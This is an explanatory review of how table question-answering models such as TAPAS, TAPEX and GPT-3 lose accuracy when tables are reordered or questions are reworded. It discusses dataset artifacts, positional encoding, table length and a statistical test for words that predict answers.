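In a preliminary analysis of WikiTableQuestions, Zhao and colleagues found that "how many" is tied to counting and that answers often come from the first three or last two rows of the table. They think the crowd workers were more likely to write questions about those rows. They don't report how often either pattern occurs. The frequency matters particularly for the row pattern, because many answers would come from those five rows even if people chose rows at random. Pasupat and Liang selected tables with at least eight rows for the dataset, and five rows are 62.5% of an eight-row table and 25% of a 20-row table.

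The instructions may have added to the skew. For each question, Pasupat and Liang showed the worker one of 36 prompts to encourage complex wording, and one prompt asked for a question containing the word "first" or a synonym. Row order matters too. In a sample of 200 questions, 24.5% required finding the row with the largest or smallest value. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024) point out in *FREB-TQA* that most tables in these datasets are sorted. If a table lists candidates from most votes to fewest, a model can answer "Who received the least amount of votes?" by taking the last row, without comparing any numbers.

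Some questions are about a row's position, such as "What is the name of the actor in the first row?" Position is not an artifact in these questions, so Zhou's group used a list of telltale words to filter them out, removing about 10% of WikiTableQuestions.

There is some direct evidence that models use row position. In *TableFormer*, Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) give TAPAS a table of two songs, the first 5:02 long and the second 5:00, and ask for the longest length. TAPAS answers 5:00. When the first row moves to the end, it answers 5:02, so it picks the last row both times. They blame a bias in the training data, but a single example cannot establish that. Zhou and colleagues tested position on a larger scale, using questions that need only one cell and moving the row with the answer to the top, middle or bottom third of the table. Accuracy fell substantially when the row was at the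 bottom. A model may therefore favor the end of the table for questions about extremes and the beginning for simple lookups. A general preference for both ends would not explain the drop in accuracy at the bottom.

The third pattern in RobuT is that questions repeat column names exactly. Here Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier work on text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question into a database query. In *KaggleDBQA*, Lee, Polozov and Richardson (2021) found that 52.4% of training questions in Spider, a large text-to-SQL dataset, name every column the query returns, and 40.8% name every column used to filter the rows. In their own dataset, the shares are 24.6% and 8.7%. They attribute the difference to the fact that Spider's question writers could see the column names, while theirs saw descriptions of the columns and instructions to avoid copying phrases from the headings.

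The questions in WikiSQL, one of the datasets in RobuT, acquired their column names in another way. As *Seq2SQL* (2017) describes, software generated a stiff question from each SQL query, and crowd workers paraphrased it. Two other workers checked the meaning, and the researchers discarded paraphrases whose spelling differed too little from the generated question. A worker could still satisfy this rule by keeping the column name and rewording the rest. Neither RobuT nor the KaggleDBQA comparison gives a percentage for WikiSQL or WikiTableQuestions.

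A column name that appears in the question is a legitimate clue, as "how many" is, but a model shouldn't need the exact word. *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (2020) notes that in practice people usually refer to columns by other names. For instance, in one KaggleDBQA database, a question about "federal revenue" concerns a column called "t_fed_rev".

Herzig and colleagues found another artifact in WikiSQL. About 17% of the development questions call for a sum, average or count, but for each of these operations, more than 98% of the questions apply it to one cell or none. The average of one number is that number, so a model can skip the operation and copy the cell. When Herzig's group removed the part of TAPAS's training that teaches operations, its accuracy on WikiSQL fell only from 84.7% to 82.6%. Even on counting questions, the version that could not count scored 28.2%,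 less than half the full version's 66.5%, by selecting a cell that happened to contain 0 or 1.

### How RobuT alters tables and questions

RobuT measures how much accuracy depends on features like these. Zhao and colleagues took development examples from WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL and SQA, which breaks complex WikiTableQuestions items into sequences of simpler ones. They paired these examples with altered versions that should have the same answer. Software shuffled the rows and columns, and 15 graduate students spent about a month on the other changes.

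The paper reports 143,477 pairs in total, but its counts for the three datasets add up to 138,149. That sum includes 12,036 unaltered development questions, so about 126,000 pairs are altered. A question can appear several times with different alterations.

There are ten types of alteration. The examples below come from the paper, except those for abbreviations, row order, column order and the mixed type, which are illustrations.

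| Part altered | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Synonym | "Runner-up" becomes "second place" |
| Header | Abbreviation | "Number" becomes "No." |
| Content | Row order | The 2012 Olympics move above the 1896 Olympics |
| Content | Column order | "Country" moves in front of "Year" |
| Content | Column extension | "Score" becomes "Home Team Score" and "Away Team Score" |
| Content | Column masking | "Ranking" disappears because "Total Points" implies it |
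| Content | Column adding | A table of soccer goals gains a "Crowd" column |
| Question | Word level | "The first Chinese star map" becomes "the earliest Chinese star map" |
| Question | Sentence level | "When was the first game…" becomes "Please provide me with the date…" |
| Mixed | Two or three changes at different levels | The rows change order and the question changes wording |

When shuffling rows and columns, the researchers left out questions about absolute position, such as "what is the last region listed on the table?" To add columns, they used a search program to find three related tables for each original, and annotators chose columns that suited the subject.

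The annotators reworded questions while seeing live answers from TaBERT-small, a model also based on BERT. They had to find wordings that changed the model's answer but kept the question's meaning. The results on reworded questions therefore overstate how often an ordinary paraphrase would mislead a similar model. The changes to headers and table content were not selected this way.

Two evaluators used a five-point scale to rate 100 human-made examples of each type except the shuffles and the mixed type. Between 90% and 96% averaged at least 4. This is good evidence that the edits were sensible, but Zhao's group does not report human accuracy on the altered questions, so some may be harder for people too. For example, one paraphrase changes "Who had more points, Takaji Mori or Junji Kwano?" to "Who performed better?", which a reader could reasonably judge by something other than points.

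### How far accuracy fell

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned TAPAS, TAPEX and OmniTab on the original training questions. They also tested TableFormer, a TAPAS variant from Yang's group, which removes row and column numbers from the input. They tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, giving it two worked examples in the prompt.

They report accuracy before and after each alteration, along with *robustness accuracy*:

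robustness accuracy = questions answered correctly both before and after ÷ questions answered correctly before

The table gives results on WikiTableQuestions. The first row shows percentage accuracy on the unaltered development set. The other cells show the change in accuracy in percentage points, with robustness accuracy in brackets.

| Alteration | TAPAS | TableFormer | TAPEX | OmniTab | GPT-3 |
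|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 51.3 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 42.9 |
| Header synonym | −6.2 (81.1) | −5.9 (83.2) | −5.9 (84.6) | −4.5 (88.0) | −1.8 (90.7) |
| Header abbreviation | −8.3 (76.1) | −8.2 (76.9) | −6.1 (83.7) | −2.8 (89.5) | −2.3 (93.8) |
| Row order | −7.4 (74.8) | −0.1 (97.0) | −11.2 (71.7) | −9.4 (77.8) | −4.4 (90.2) |
| Column order | −3.2 (86.5) | −0.2 (99.1) | −5.9 (81.4) | −2.4 (89.2) | −0.9 (93.3) |
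| Column extension | −8.4 (73.4) | −7.5 (74.8) | −13.4 (71.4) | −11.6 (74.7) | −5.7 (81.4) |
| Column masking | −2.7 (91.0) | −3.3 (87.2) | −2.3 (94.6) | −2.4 (94.9) | −0.5 (97.0) |
| Column adding | −1.8 (89.3) | −3.2 (83.5) | −7.0 (80.1) | −4.4 (84.8) | −4.5 (85.6) |
| Question, word level | −7.0 (77.8) | −6.8 (78.5) | −5.5 (84.3) | −3.9 (86.8) | −0.9 (93.7) |
| Question, sentence level | −4.5 (80.8) | −5.6 (77.1) | −5.3 (84.0) | −2.8 (87.0) | −0.5 (94.2) |
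| Mixed | −12.5 (64.7) | −12.3 (63.4) | −12.5 (70.5) | – | −6.8 (83.2) |

OmniTab's mixed result is missing because the printed scores do not match the printed difference between them.

TAPEX was less stable than its net change in accuracy suggests. Row shuffling lowered its accuracy from 56.9% to 45.7%, a net loss of 11.2 points. After shuffling, 71.7% of its correct answers were still correct (its robustness accuracy), so it answered 0.717 × 56.9 = 40.8% of all examples correctly both times. It therefore lost 56.9 − 40.8 = 16.1 points and gained 45.7 − 40.8 = 4.9 points on examples it had previously got wrong. Altogether, about one example in five changed from right to wrong or the reverse, although the content of the tables stayed the same.

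The gains do not indicate better understanding. In the two-song example, TAPAS gained a correct answer when the longest song happened to move to the row the model tended to select. Before RobuT, Yang and colleagues found similar instability on SQA. When they shuffled both rows and columns, the accuracy of the large version of TAPAS fell from 66.8% to 60.5%, and at least 15.1% of its answers changed between right and wrong. This implies that roughly 11% of answers went from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right.

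The type of alteration that harms performance most depends on the dataset. This table compares robustness accuracy on WikiTableQuestions (WTQ) and WikiSQL for four of the types.

| Alteration | Dataset | TAPAS | TAPEX | OmniTab | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header synonym | WTQ | 81.1 | 84.6 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Header synonym | WikiSQL | 73.1 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 91.8 |
| Question, word level | WTQ | 77.8 | 84.3 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
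| Question, word level | WikiSQL | 68.0 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 92.2 |
| Row order | WTQ | 74.8 | 71.7 | 77.8 | 90.2 |
| Row order | WikiSQL | 91.1 | 86.2 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| Column extension | WTQ | 73.4 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 81.4 |
| Column extension | WikiSQL | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.6 | 56.4 |

The fine-tuned models were more sensitive to changes in wording on WikiSQL and to row order on WikiTableQuestions. This is roughly what we would expect from how the datasets were made. WikiSQL's questions come from templates that contain the column names. Software chose what those questions ask about, so no writer's preference for certain rows could affect them, whereas people chose the rows for WikiTableQuestions. The comparison is only suggestive because the datasets also differ in difficulty. Many WikiTableQuestions items require finding an extreme value or a neighboring row, which is easier for any reader when the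 table is sorted.

Column extension probably tests something else. After this edit, the fine-tuned models and GPT-3 all kept only 56% to 59% of their correct answers on WikiSQL, and the results on SQA were similar. If a question asks for a score and the edited table has separate columns for the home and away teams, the original answer "3–0" may no longer be in any cell. Exact match might then mark a careful reader's answer wrong, so at least part of the loss may come from the edit itself.

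### Why GPT-3 lost less

GPT-3 had the highest robustness accuracy on WikiTableQuestions for seven of the ten types of change. TableFormer did better when the rows or columns were reordered, and TAPAS did better when new columns were added. GPT-3's advantage over the fine-tuned models was greatest for reworded questions on WikiSQL, where word-level changes lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 72.2% and TAPEX's from 85.8% to 64.2%.

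To limit costs, Zhao's group tested GPT-3 on only 200 randomly chosen examples of each type of alteration, so a loss of 0.5 points corresponds to one example. On WikiTableQuestions, GPT-3 answered about 86 of 200 correctly before an alteration, which gives its robustness accuracy a margin of error of about six points. The figures for row shuffling are also slightly inconsistent. If GPT-3 kept 90.2% of an initial 42.9%, it should have scored at least 38.7% afterwards, but the paper gives 38.5%. GPT-3's lead over TAPAS is too large for sampling error to explain on most types of alteration, but its lead over OmniTab is often less certain.

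A model can also be robust without being very accurate. TAPEX and OmniTab scored higher than GPT-3 on WikiTableQuestions after every alteration with usable figures, because they started 14 to 18 points ahead. If the questions GPT-3 initially answered correctly were mostly the easier ones, it would tend to still answer more of them correctly after an alteration. Comparing the models only on questions they all initially answered correctly would remove this difference in difficulty.

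On the mixed alterations, robustness accuracy was similar for three models from the same family, at 82.5% for the older text-davinci-002, 83.2% for the text-davinci-003 version used in the main comparison, and 84.9% for gpt-3.5-turbo. These differences are well within the margin of error.

Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations for GPT-3's smaller losses. It is much larger and was trained on far more text, which may help it recognize unfamiliar wording. It was also not fine-tuned on these datasets, whereas the other models could learn shortcuts from thousands of questions with the same artifacts. The second explanation is an inference, because GPT-3 differs from the other models in size, general training and exposure to the datasets all at once. Zhao's group did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the original questions to see whether it would become more brittle. They did use GPT-3 and a related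 model to write altered training examples, which recovered part of the fine-tuned models' losses. They did not report separate results for answers in the first three or last two rows and for answers elsewhere, which would show whether the losses follow the pattern they had noticed in the data.

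## Is the data to blame when a table model fails?

Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the fine-tuned models' losses to artifacts in the training questions. A drop after shuffling doesn't prove this, because it could have at least two other causes. The table's input format may make the model's calculations depend on row order, so that reordering the rows changes the answer even if the training data had no skew. Or the model may have trouble finding cells in long tables, and shuffling may move the right cell somewhere harder to find.

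All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If models learn an artifact, the losses should be largest on questions that the artifact helps to answer, and a model trained on data without it should keep its accuracy. If the table encoding is at fault, models that never trained on the dataset should lose accuracy too, while a model that cannot detect row order should not. If length is the problem, the losses should be smaller on short tables.

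### Evidence for learned artifacts

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured how much each word of a question contributes to a model's output. Their method, *integrated gradients*, compares the real input x with an uninformative baseline x′, in this case the same table with an empty question. It moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and records how strongly the probability F of a particular output responds to each part of the input. The contribution of part i is

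IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full question. The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). As an illustration, let F = 0.2 + 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₁x₂, and let both inputs go from 0 to 1. The integrals give 0.65 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂, which together make up the rise in F from 0.2 to 1.

Neural Programmer, a 2017 table model, answers a question by choosing a sequence of four operations and the columns to apply them to. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", it chose "reset", "prev", "first" and "print". "Prev" in effect excludes the last row, "first" takes the first row, and "print" returns the nation. The answer was correct only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals and the winner was not in the last row.

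The word "gold" contributed 0.98 to the choice of "first", while "most" contributed −0.62. The largest contribution, 1.96, came from an extra input that records which column names match the question. All the contributions add up to 0.99, so the question raised the probability of "first" from almost zero to almost one. With an empty question, the system would have chosen "max", which compares the values.

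Mudrakarta's group then altered the tables and questions of WikiTableQuestions without retraining the system.

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5 |
| Perturbed tables | 23 |
| Words such as "at", "the" and "is" removed | 28.5 |
| One empty phrase added, such as "in not many words" | 10.0 to 23.5 |
| Four empty phrases combined | 3.3 |
| Two control phrases combined ("please answer", "do you know") | 27.1 |

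The researchers chose the four phrases because they contain words that trigger particular operations. "Not", for example, triggers "next", "last" and "min". The control phrases contain no such words and lowered accuracy much less. The figure of 3.3% overstates the effect on an ordinary question, because a question counts as correct only if the system answers it correctly with every phrase, placed both before and after it. The combined control test used only two phrases. The figure for removed words can only show a loss, because the researchers removed words only from questions that the system had answered correctly.

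The system also had default operations for each table, and about 37% of the operations it chose were the same as when the question was empty. For medal tables, the default sequence was "reset, prev, max, print", which leaves out the last row. This makes sense when the last row contains totals, as it usually does in medal tables, but not when it doesn't. An order-dependent encoding alone would not produce this default, because the system has to learn from examples that medal tables end in totals. Its dependence on a few words also points to the training examples. Four words ("many", "number", "after" and "total"), a marker for matches with table cells and the column-matching input were enough for more than half of its accuracy.

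Mudrakarta and colleagues found that when ADDSENT's false sentences left out a noun or adjective important to a SQuAD model, 63% of them failed to mislead the model, compared with 40% of the other false sentences.

### Moving, removing and changing cells

A wrong answer to a table question can come from finding the wrong cells or from miscalculating with the right ones. Zhou and colleagues built FREB-TQA to tell these failures apart. It contains 8,590 questions from WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL, SQA and TAT-QA, a dataset of financial tables. The benchmark separates questions that need only one cell from questions that require counting, comparing or calculating, and it tests three abilities:

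- Finding the right cell after rows or columns move, or after the table is transposed so that rows become columns.
- Using the cells that determine the answer. The test removes those cells, removes the whole table or moves the relevant rows.
- Calculating or comparing correctly after values in the table change.

The systems were TAPAS, TAPEX, OmniTab, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, GPT-3.5 with three worked examples, and Binder, which has GPT-3.5 write a database query and then runs it. For the retrieval tests, Zhou's group used only tables that fit into TAPAS's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models' failures were not caused by cutting off part of the table.

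The table shows the change in exact match, in percentage points, when the row with the answer moves to the bottom third.

| Dataset | TAPAS | TAPEX | OmniTab | LLaMA 2 | GPT-3.5 | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | −0.7 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 | −3.4 |
| WikiSQL | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| SQA | −4.8 | −4.7 | −4.6 | −4.9 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| TAT-QA | −3.8 | −3.1 | −2.6 | −3.9 | −3.8 | −3.1 |

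Zhou's group infer a strong positional bias from the average over the four datasets, but results vary widely between datasets. TAPAS receives row numbers in all of them, yet it lost almost nothing on WikiSQL and nearly five points on SQA. So encoding row order allows a model to depend on position but does not force it to. The difference between WikiSQL and SQA favors the artifact explanation, since software chose what WikiSQL's questions ask about and people chose for SQA. However, GPT-3.5 lost even more on SQA than TAPAS did, even though it was not fine-tuned on SQA's training questions. The SQA result is also less certain, because the test had at most 157 questions from that dataset, compared with about 6,000 from WikiSQL. A five-point loss there is only seven or eight questions.

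Transposing the tables lowered exact match far more. The table gives average exact match on the original tables and the change in points after transposing. The last column shows the change for models that Zhou's group fine-tuned further on transposed tables.

| Model | Original tables | Transposed | Transposed, after more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 79.8 | −55.4 | −43.1 |
| OmniTab | 82.2 | −57.8 | −41.7 |
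| TAPAS | 71.8 | −61.0 | −46.8 |
| Binder | 67.6 | −51.9 | – |
| LLaMA 2 | 61.1 | −30.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | −17.3 | – |

A model's failure on transposed tables is weak evidence for annotation artifacts. Headers at the top of a table don't reveal the answer, so a model that relies on their position was trained on too few layouts but hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut. Zhou's group suggests that GPT-3.5 did better because its general training included more kinds of tables. Binder uses the same language model and still lost 52 points, probably because its queries refer to columns by name and a transposed table has those names down the side.

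Removing the relevant cells gave the clearest example of an artifact in the benchmark. On the TAT-QA questions that require calculation or comparison, TAPEX and OmniTab were right only about 10% of the time before the removal. Without the cells needed for the answer, they still scored 5.4% and 6.1%, or about 29 and 33 of 539 questions. The correct answer to all the questions they still got right was "2019", so these fine-tuned models had evidently learned that it is a common answer. Row order and table length can't explain these results, because the tables no longer contained the evidence. GPT-3.5 fell from 36.2% to 1.7%, and to zero when the whole table was missing.

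The same test is harder to interpret on WikiTableQuestions. TAPAS kept 8.2% accuracy without the relevant cells and 2.8% without the table, while GPT-3.5 kept 16.5% and 7.0%. Some of these answers may come from general knowledge, and the remaining cells may sometimes have been enough to answer the question. A language model identified the relevant cells, and three people who checked 100 cases agreed only moderately on whether removing them made the question unanswerable.

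Zhou's group also claim that every system uses positional shortcuts on comparison questions. If a model picks the row at one end of a sorted table instead of comparing values, moving the relevant rows should affect its answers to questions with words such as "least" more than its answers to other questions. The group therefore measured how often answers changed between right and wrong for each kind of question. For TAPAS, 10.98% of answers changed on comparison questions and 4.04% on other questions, a gap of 6.94 points. The gap was 4.22 points for LLaMA 2, 1.35 for OmniTab, 0.54 for TAPEX, 0.40 for Binder and 0.22 for GPT-3.5.

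All six gaps are positive, but the paper gives no margins of error for them. Even if the 1,562 test questions divided evenly between the two kinds, GPT-3.5's gap would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, many times the gap. By the same rough calculation, TAPAS's gap is about five times its standard error and LLaMA 2's a little over twice. The evidence is good for TAPAS, moderate for LLaMA 2 and too weak to support the claim for the other four. Comparison questions also require reading several cells, which could make their answers less stable even if the model uses no shortcut. GPT-3.5 and Binder, the two systems that were not fine-tuned on the dataset, have the smallest gaps, as expected if artifacts cause the gaps, but the gap for TAPEX, which was fine-tuned, is hardly larger.

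To test the last ability, annotators changed one or two values in tables cut down to the relevant part. One edit raised Olsson's votes from 4 to 361, which left Leslie with the fewest, at 15. When an edit changed the correct answer, 30.0% of TAPEX's results on WikiTableQuestions switched between right and wrong, compared with 5.7% when it did not. For TAPAS, which selects cells and leaves the calculation to a program, the figures were 16.4% and 3.8%. TAPEX can apparently handle an unfamiliar number but often fails to work out the new answer.

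Cutting irrelevant cells from the tables raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 38.9% to 51.7%, but TAPEX's only from 47.6% to 48.0%. This is some evidence that long tables were a substantial problem for GPT-3.5 and a minor one for TAPEX. The gain is not due to length alone, because removing irrelevant cells also does part of the model's search for the answer.

### A model that cannot see row order

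TableFormer, the TAPAS variant that Yang and colleagues designed, provides the main argument for blaming the encoding. TAPAS needs its row numbers to know which cells belong together, but the numbers also reveal which row comes first. TableFormer removes the row and column numbers and restarts the count of word positions in every cell. It represents the table's structure through *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each word should draw on every other word. The score for words i and j is

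Aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(i, j)

The vectors qᵢ and kⱼ are computed from the two words, and d is their length. The added number b(i, j) depends only on how the words are related. There are 13 relations, including "same row", "same column" and "cell to its column header", and the model learns a number for each. None of the relations depends on the order of the rows, so shuffling the rows leaves all the scores the same.

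Yang's group checked that these relations can replace the numbering. On SQA's development questions, removing the row, column and overall position numbers lowered TAPAS's accuracy from 57.6% to 29.1%, but TableFormer's only from 62.2% to 61.9%. Without the "same row" relation, TableFormer's accuracy fell to about 32%. A model evidently needs information about which cells share a row, but not about the row's position.

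The group then trained four matched pairs of TAPAS and TableFormer models and shuffled the rows and columns of the SQA test tables. TAPAS lost 3.7 to 6.5 points, and TableFormer lost at most 0.1. TableFormer's small loss came from tables with identical columns, where only one copy counted as correct. On TabFact, a dataset for checking statements against tables, TAPAS lost only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues later found the same contrast on WikiTableQuestions.

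Comparing TAPAS with TableFormer does not establish whether the encoding alone caused TAPAS's losses or whether skewed training data was also necessary. Both models had the same training data, but TableFormer cannot detect row order, so it could not learn a shortcut based on it, however strong the artifact in the data. Its stability is therefore consistent with both explanations, and shows only that a model must receive information about row order to fail in this way. The encoding also cannot explain failures on reworded questions and headers, where TableFormer did about as badly as TAPAS.

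As a tradeoff, TableFormer cannot answer questions about the order of the table, such as "which one is at the top of the table". Yang's group found only four such questions among 1,800 SQA questions.

### Language models without fine-tuning on the dataset

Artifacts in a dataset's training questions do not seem to be the only cause, because models that were not fine-tuned on those questions also become less accurate when tables are reordered. Xing, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MMTU*, a benchmark of 28,136 questions covering 25 kinds of table work, from answering questions to cleaning data. GPT-5, GPT-5-Chat, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 all became less accurate when the researchers shuffled the tables. The researchers left the three leftmost columns in place, since those often identify what each row is about, but shuffling columns still reduced accuracy more than shuffling rows.

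Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, shuffled tables from three question-answering datasets after removing questions that depend on the order. Gemini 2.5, which did not see the tables, scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the reference answer. These are the average scores on WikiTableQuestions.

| Model | Original | Rows reversed | Columns reversed | Random order | Worst of 20 random orders |
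|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The tables averaged only ten rows and five columns, so length is an unlikely cause. A shortcut of taking the first or last row doesn't fit the results well either. Reversing the rows of a sorted table moves the highest value from one end to the other, which should greatly lower the score of a model that uses this shortcut, but GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.04. It fell by 0.13 when the columns were reversed, even though this leaves the row order unchanged.

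Dong and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the table becomes text. A program writes it out row by row, so moving a row leaves its word order intact, but moving a column changes the word order in every row. *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in *representations* of tables, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from them. Across 3,791 reordered tables derived from 20 originals, the representations changed more when the columns moved than when the rows did. This test involved no questions or answers, so question writers' habits cannot explain this difference.

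Dong's group also used the model's gradients to search for table arrangements that made the correct answer less likely, which lowered Qwen's score to 0.26. They measured attention in one Llama 3.1 example, where the question asked which sports competition had the largest average attendance. After they rearranged the table, attention to the cell with the correct figure fell from 0.0082 to 0.0025 and shifted to other rows, though one example cannot establish how often this happens.

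These results show that a model can depend on order without artifacts in one dataset's training questions. Training data may still be partly to blame. Wikipedia tables are common in the text used for general training, so a language model may have seen the original tables or learned that important columns usually come first. A sorted table can also be easier to use for a reader who doesn't rely on any shortcut.

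Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, controlled more closely for the content of the table. In 60 tables with errors that affect the answer to a question, they moved the faulty rows as a block without changing any values. GPT-5 Mini found all the faulty rows in 43.9% of trials when the rows were near the front of the table and 60.6% when they were near the back. The rate rose from 61.1% to 72.8% for Qwen Plus and from 47.8% to 59.4% for MiniMax-M2.5. The increases were smaller when the models could inspect the table with code.

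Finding errors is a different task from answering questions, and the position effect is the opposite of the one in FREB-TQA, where answers near the bottom were harder to find. Position clearly affects these models, but later rows are not always harder.

The evidence that length matters is also fairly strong. When Xing and colleagues divided the questions for each task into four groups by table length, all four models did worse as the tables grew longer. They also hid a fact in a large table and asked the model to retrieve it. Leading models rarely fail this test in ordinary text, but GPT-4o struggled with it in tables, especially those with many columns. Length therefore lowers accuracy even on unshuffled tables. Shuffling doesn't change a table's length, so it can make length matter only by moving the relevant cells.

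### Why RobuT and FREB-TQA disagree

GPT-3 was the most robust model on most of RobuT's alterations, while Zhou and colleagues, whose benchmark measures something different, found that shuffled rows and columns hurt language models most.

RobuT shuffles tables for nearly all kinds of questions, but FREB-TQA does so only for questions that need a single cell. On WikiTableQuestions, TAPEX lost 11.2 points from row shuffling in RobuT and 3.1 in FREB-TQA, while TAPAS lost 7.4 and 0.9. Much of the fine-tuned models' loss in RobuT therefore seems to come from questions that require more than a lookup, such as finding the largest value, where a model can take a shortcut if the table is sorted. FREB-TQA's retrieval test leaves these questions out, which makes the fine-tuned models look better.

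The language models and prompts also differ. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked examples that included the reasoning. Zhou's group asked GPT-3.5 for the answer alone, and also tested a much smaller, fine-tuned LLaMA 2. The difference in prompts may be why column shuffling lowered GPT-3's score on WikiTableQuestions by only 0.9 points but GPT-3.5's by 7.3, though nobody has run both models with both prompts.

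How stable a model appears also depends on the score used. Shuffling the rows in FREB-TQA's WikiTableQuestions items lowered GPT-3.5's net accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than that of any fine-tuned model. But 11.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 7.5% for TAPAS. A language model that samples its words at random can also change its answer when the table stays the same, so some switches may be unrelated to row order.

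Finally, most of RobuT's alterations change something other than order. GPT-3 did especially well on its reworded questions and headers, which FREB-TQA does not test. GPT-3.5 was again the most robust model on transposed tables, which are in FREB-TQA but not RobuT. Neither benchmark supports a single ranking of language models against fine-tuned ones.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

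Yang's group came closest to separating the effects of artifacts from those of encoding. They trained TAPAS on extra copies of each SQA table with the rows and columns shuffled, which weakens any link between a row's position and the answer without changing the encoding. The table gives accuracy on the SQA test set and the share of answers that switched between right and wrong after shuffling.

| Model and training | Original tables (%) | Shuffled tables (%) | Answers that switched (%) |
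|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS, no shuffled copies | 61.1 | 57.4 | 14.0 |
| TAPAS, 1 shuffled copy | 63.4 | 63.4 | 9.9 |
| TAPAS, 4 shuffled copies | 65.1 | 65.0 | 8.1 |
| TAPAS, 16 shuffled copies | 62.4 | 62.2 | 7.0 |
| TableFormer, no shuffled copies | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.1 |

Adding one shuffled copy to the training data removed the net loss in accuracy, which suggests that TAPAS had learned to expect the original order. About one answer in ten still switched between right and wrong, but the gains and losses canceled out. So on SQA, the training data seems to account for the fall in accuracy, and the encoding for much of the inconsistency from one order to another.

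The separation is incomplete, because the original tables stayed in the training set and the extra copies also gave the model more varied practice. Accuracy on the original tables also rose, by up to four points. Adding more copies would not easily settle the matter. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the number of possible row and column orders grows factorially with the size of the table. A table with ten rows and five columns has about 435 million (10! × 5!).

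A cleaner experiment would train four models for the same number of steps, pairing the TAPAS and TableFormer encodings with each of two training sets. One set would keep the original tables, and the other would use the same questions but randomly reshuffle each table every time it appeared. Researchers would then test all four models on original and shuffled tables, grouped by length, and report results on comparison questions separately.

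If accuracy fell only for the TAPAS model trained on the original order, the artifact would be the cause. If the TAPAS model trained on random orders still changed its answers, the cause would be the encoding. If all four models became less accurate as tables got longer, even on unshuffled tables, length would be a separate problem.

Training another TAPAS model on tables with the rows reversed would show whether a bias toward one end of the table comes from the data. If the original model learned from its training data to answer "fewest" with the last row, the new model should pick the first row, whereas a weakness built into the encoding should remain at the same end. For general language models, researchers could run the shuffling tests before and after fine-tuning on the original questions to measure how much order dependence the dataset adds.

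## How can artifacts be found in a dataset?

Researchers found most of the artifacts described so far because they already suspected them. For example, they checked whether answers cluster in the first sentence or whether "how many" signals counting. A search that doesn't start from a suspicion can use the questions and answers alone, the record of a model's training on them, or a trained model. Searching the questions and answers alone takes the fewest resources, and a dataset's designers can do it before release, but it cannot show that any model uses the artifacts it finds.

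### Testing single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test for words that predict an answer. They assume that in a language-understanding task no single word should reveal the answer, because the surrounding text can always reverse its meaning. If every question has four options, then a quarter of the options containing any given word should be correct. The test measures the departure from that share:

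z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a particular label (such as "correct"), and p₀ is the share expected by chance. The denominator is the standard error, which is how far p typically differs from p₀ by chance.

Suppose a word appears in 200 options and 90 of them are correct. Then p is 0.45, p₀ is 0.25, the standard error is 0.031, and z is about 6.5. If the word appeared in only 20 options, 9 of them correct, p would be the same but z would be 2.1. A search through thousands of words will produce some z values that high by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words tested. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, the threshold is a z of about 5.

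Earlier studies mostly ranked words by *pointwise mutual information*, which is equivalent to ranking by p alone when the labels are balanced. Under this ranking, words that occur only once rank highest, so researchers had to choose a minimum count by hand. The z-test accounts for frequency and flags many more words in SNLI, including common ones such as "for" and "to" that are only slightly associated with one label. It also flags many question words in BoolQ.

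Shinoda and colleagues applied the test to the answer options of RACE and ReClor. These are the seven highest-scoring words in each.

| Dataset | Highest-scoring words, with z in brackets |
|---|---|
| RACE | and (23.6), above (20.7), may (20.7), b (16.5), c (13.5), might (10.5), objective (10.0) |
| ReClor | a (6.7), result (5.3), an (5.1), the (4.9), motive (4.5), not (4.3), stays (4.2) |

"Above", "b" and "c" probably come from options such as "all of the above" and "both B and C", which exam writers seem to include mostly when those options are correct. "May" and "might" weaken a statement, which makes it more likely to be true.

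The formula in Shinoda's paper lacks the "− p₀", presumably because of a misprint. Without the subtraction, a word that appeared in 10,000 options and had no connection with the answer would score 58. RACE has about 390,000 options, so many ordinary words would have scored higher than "and".

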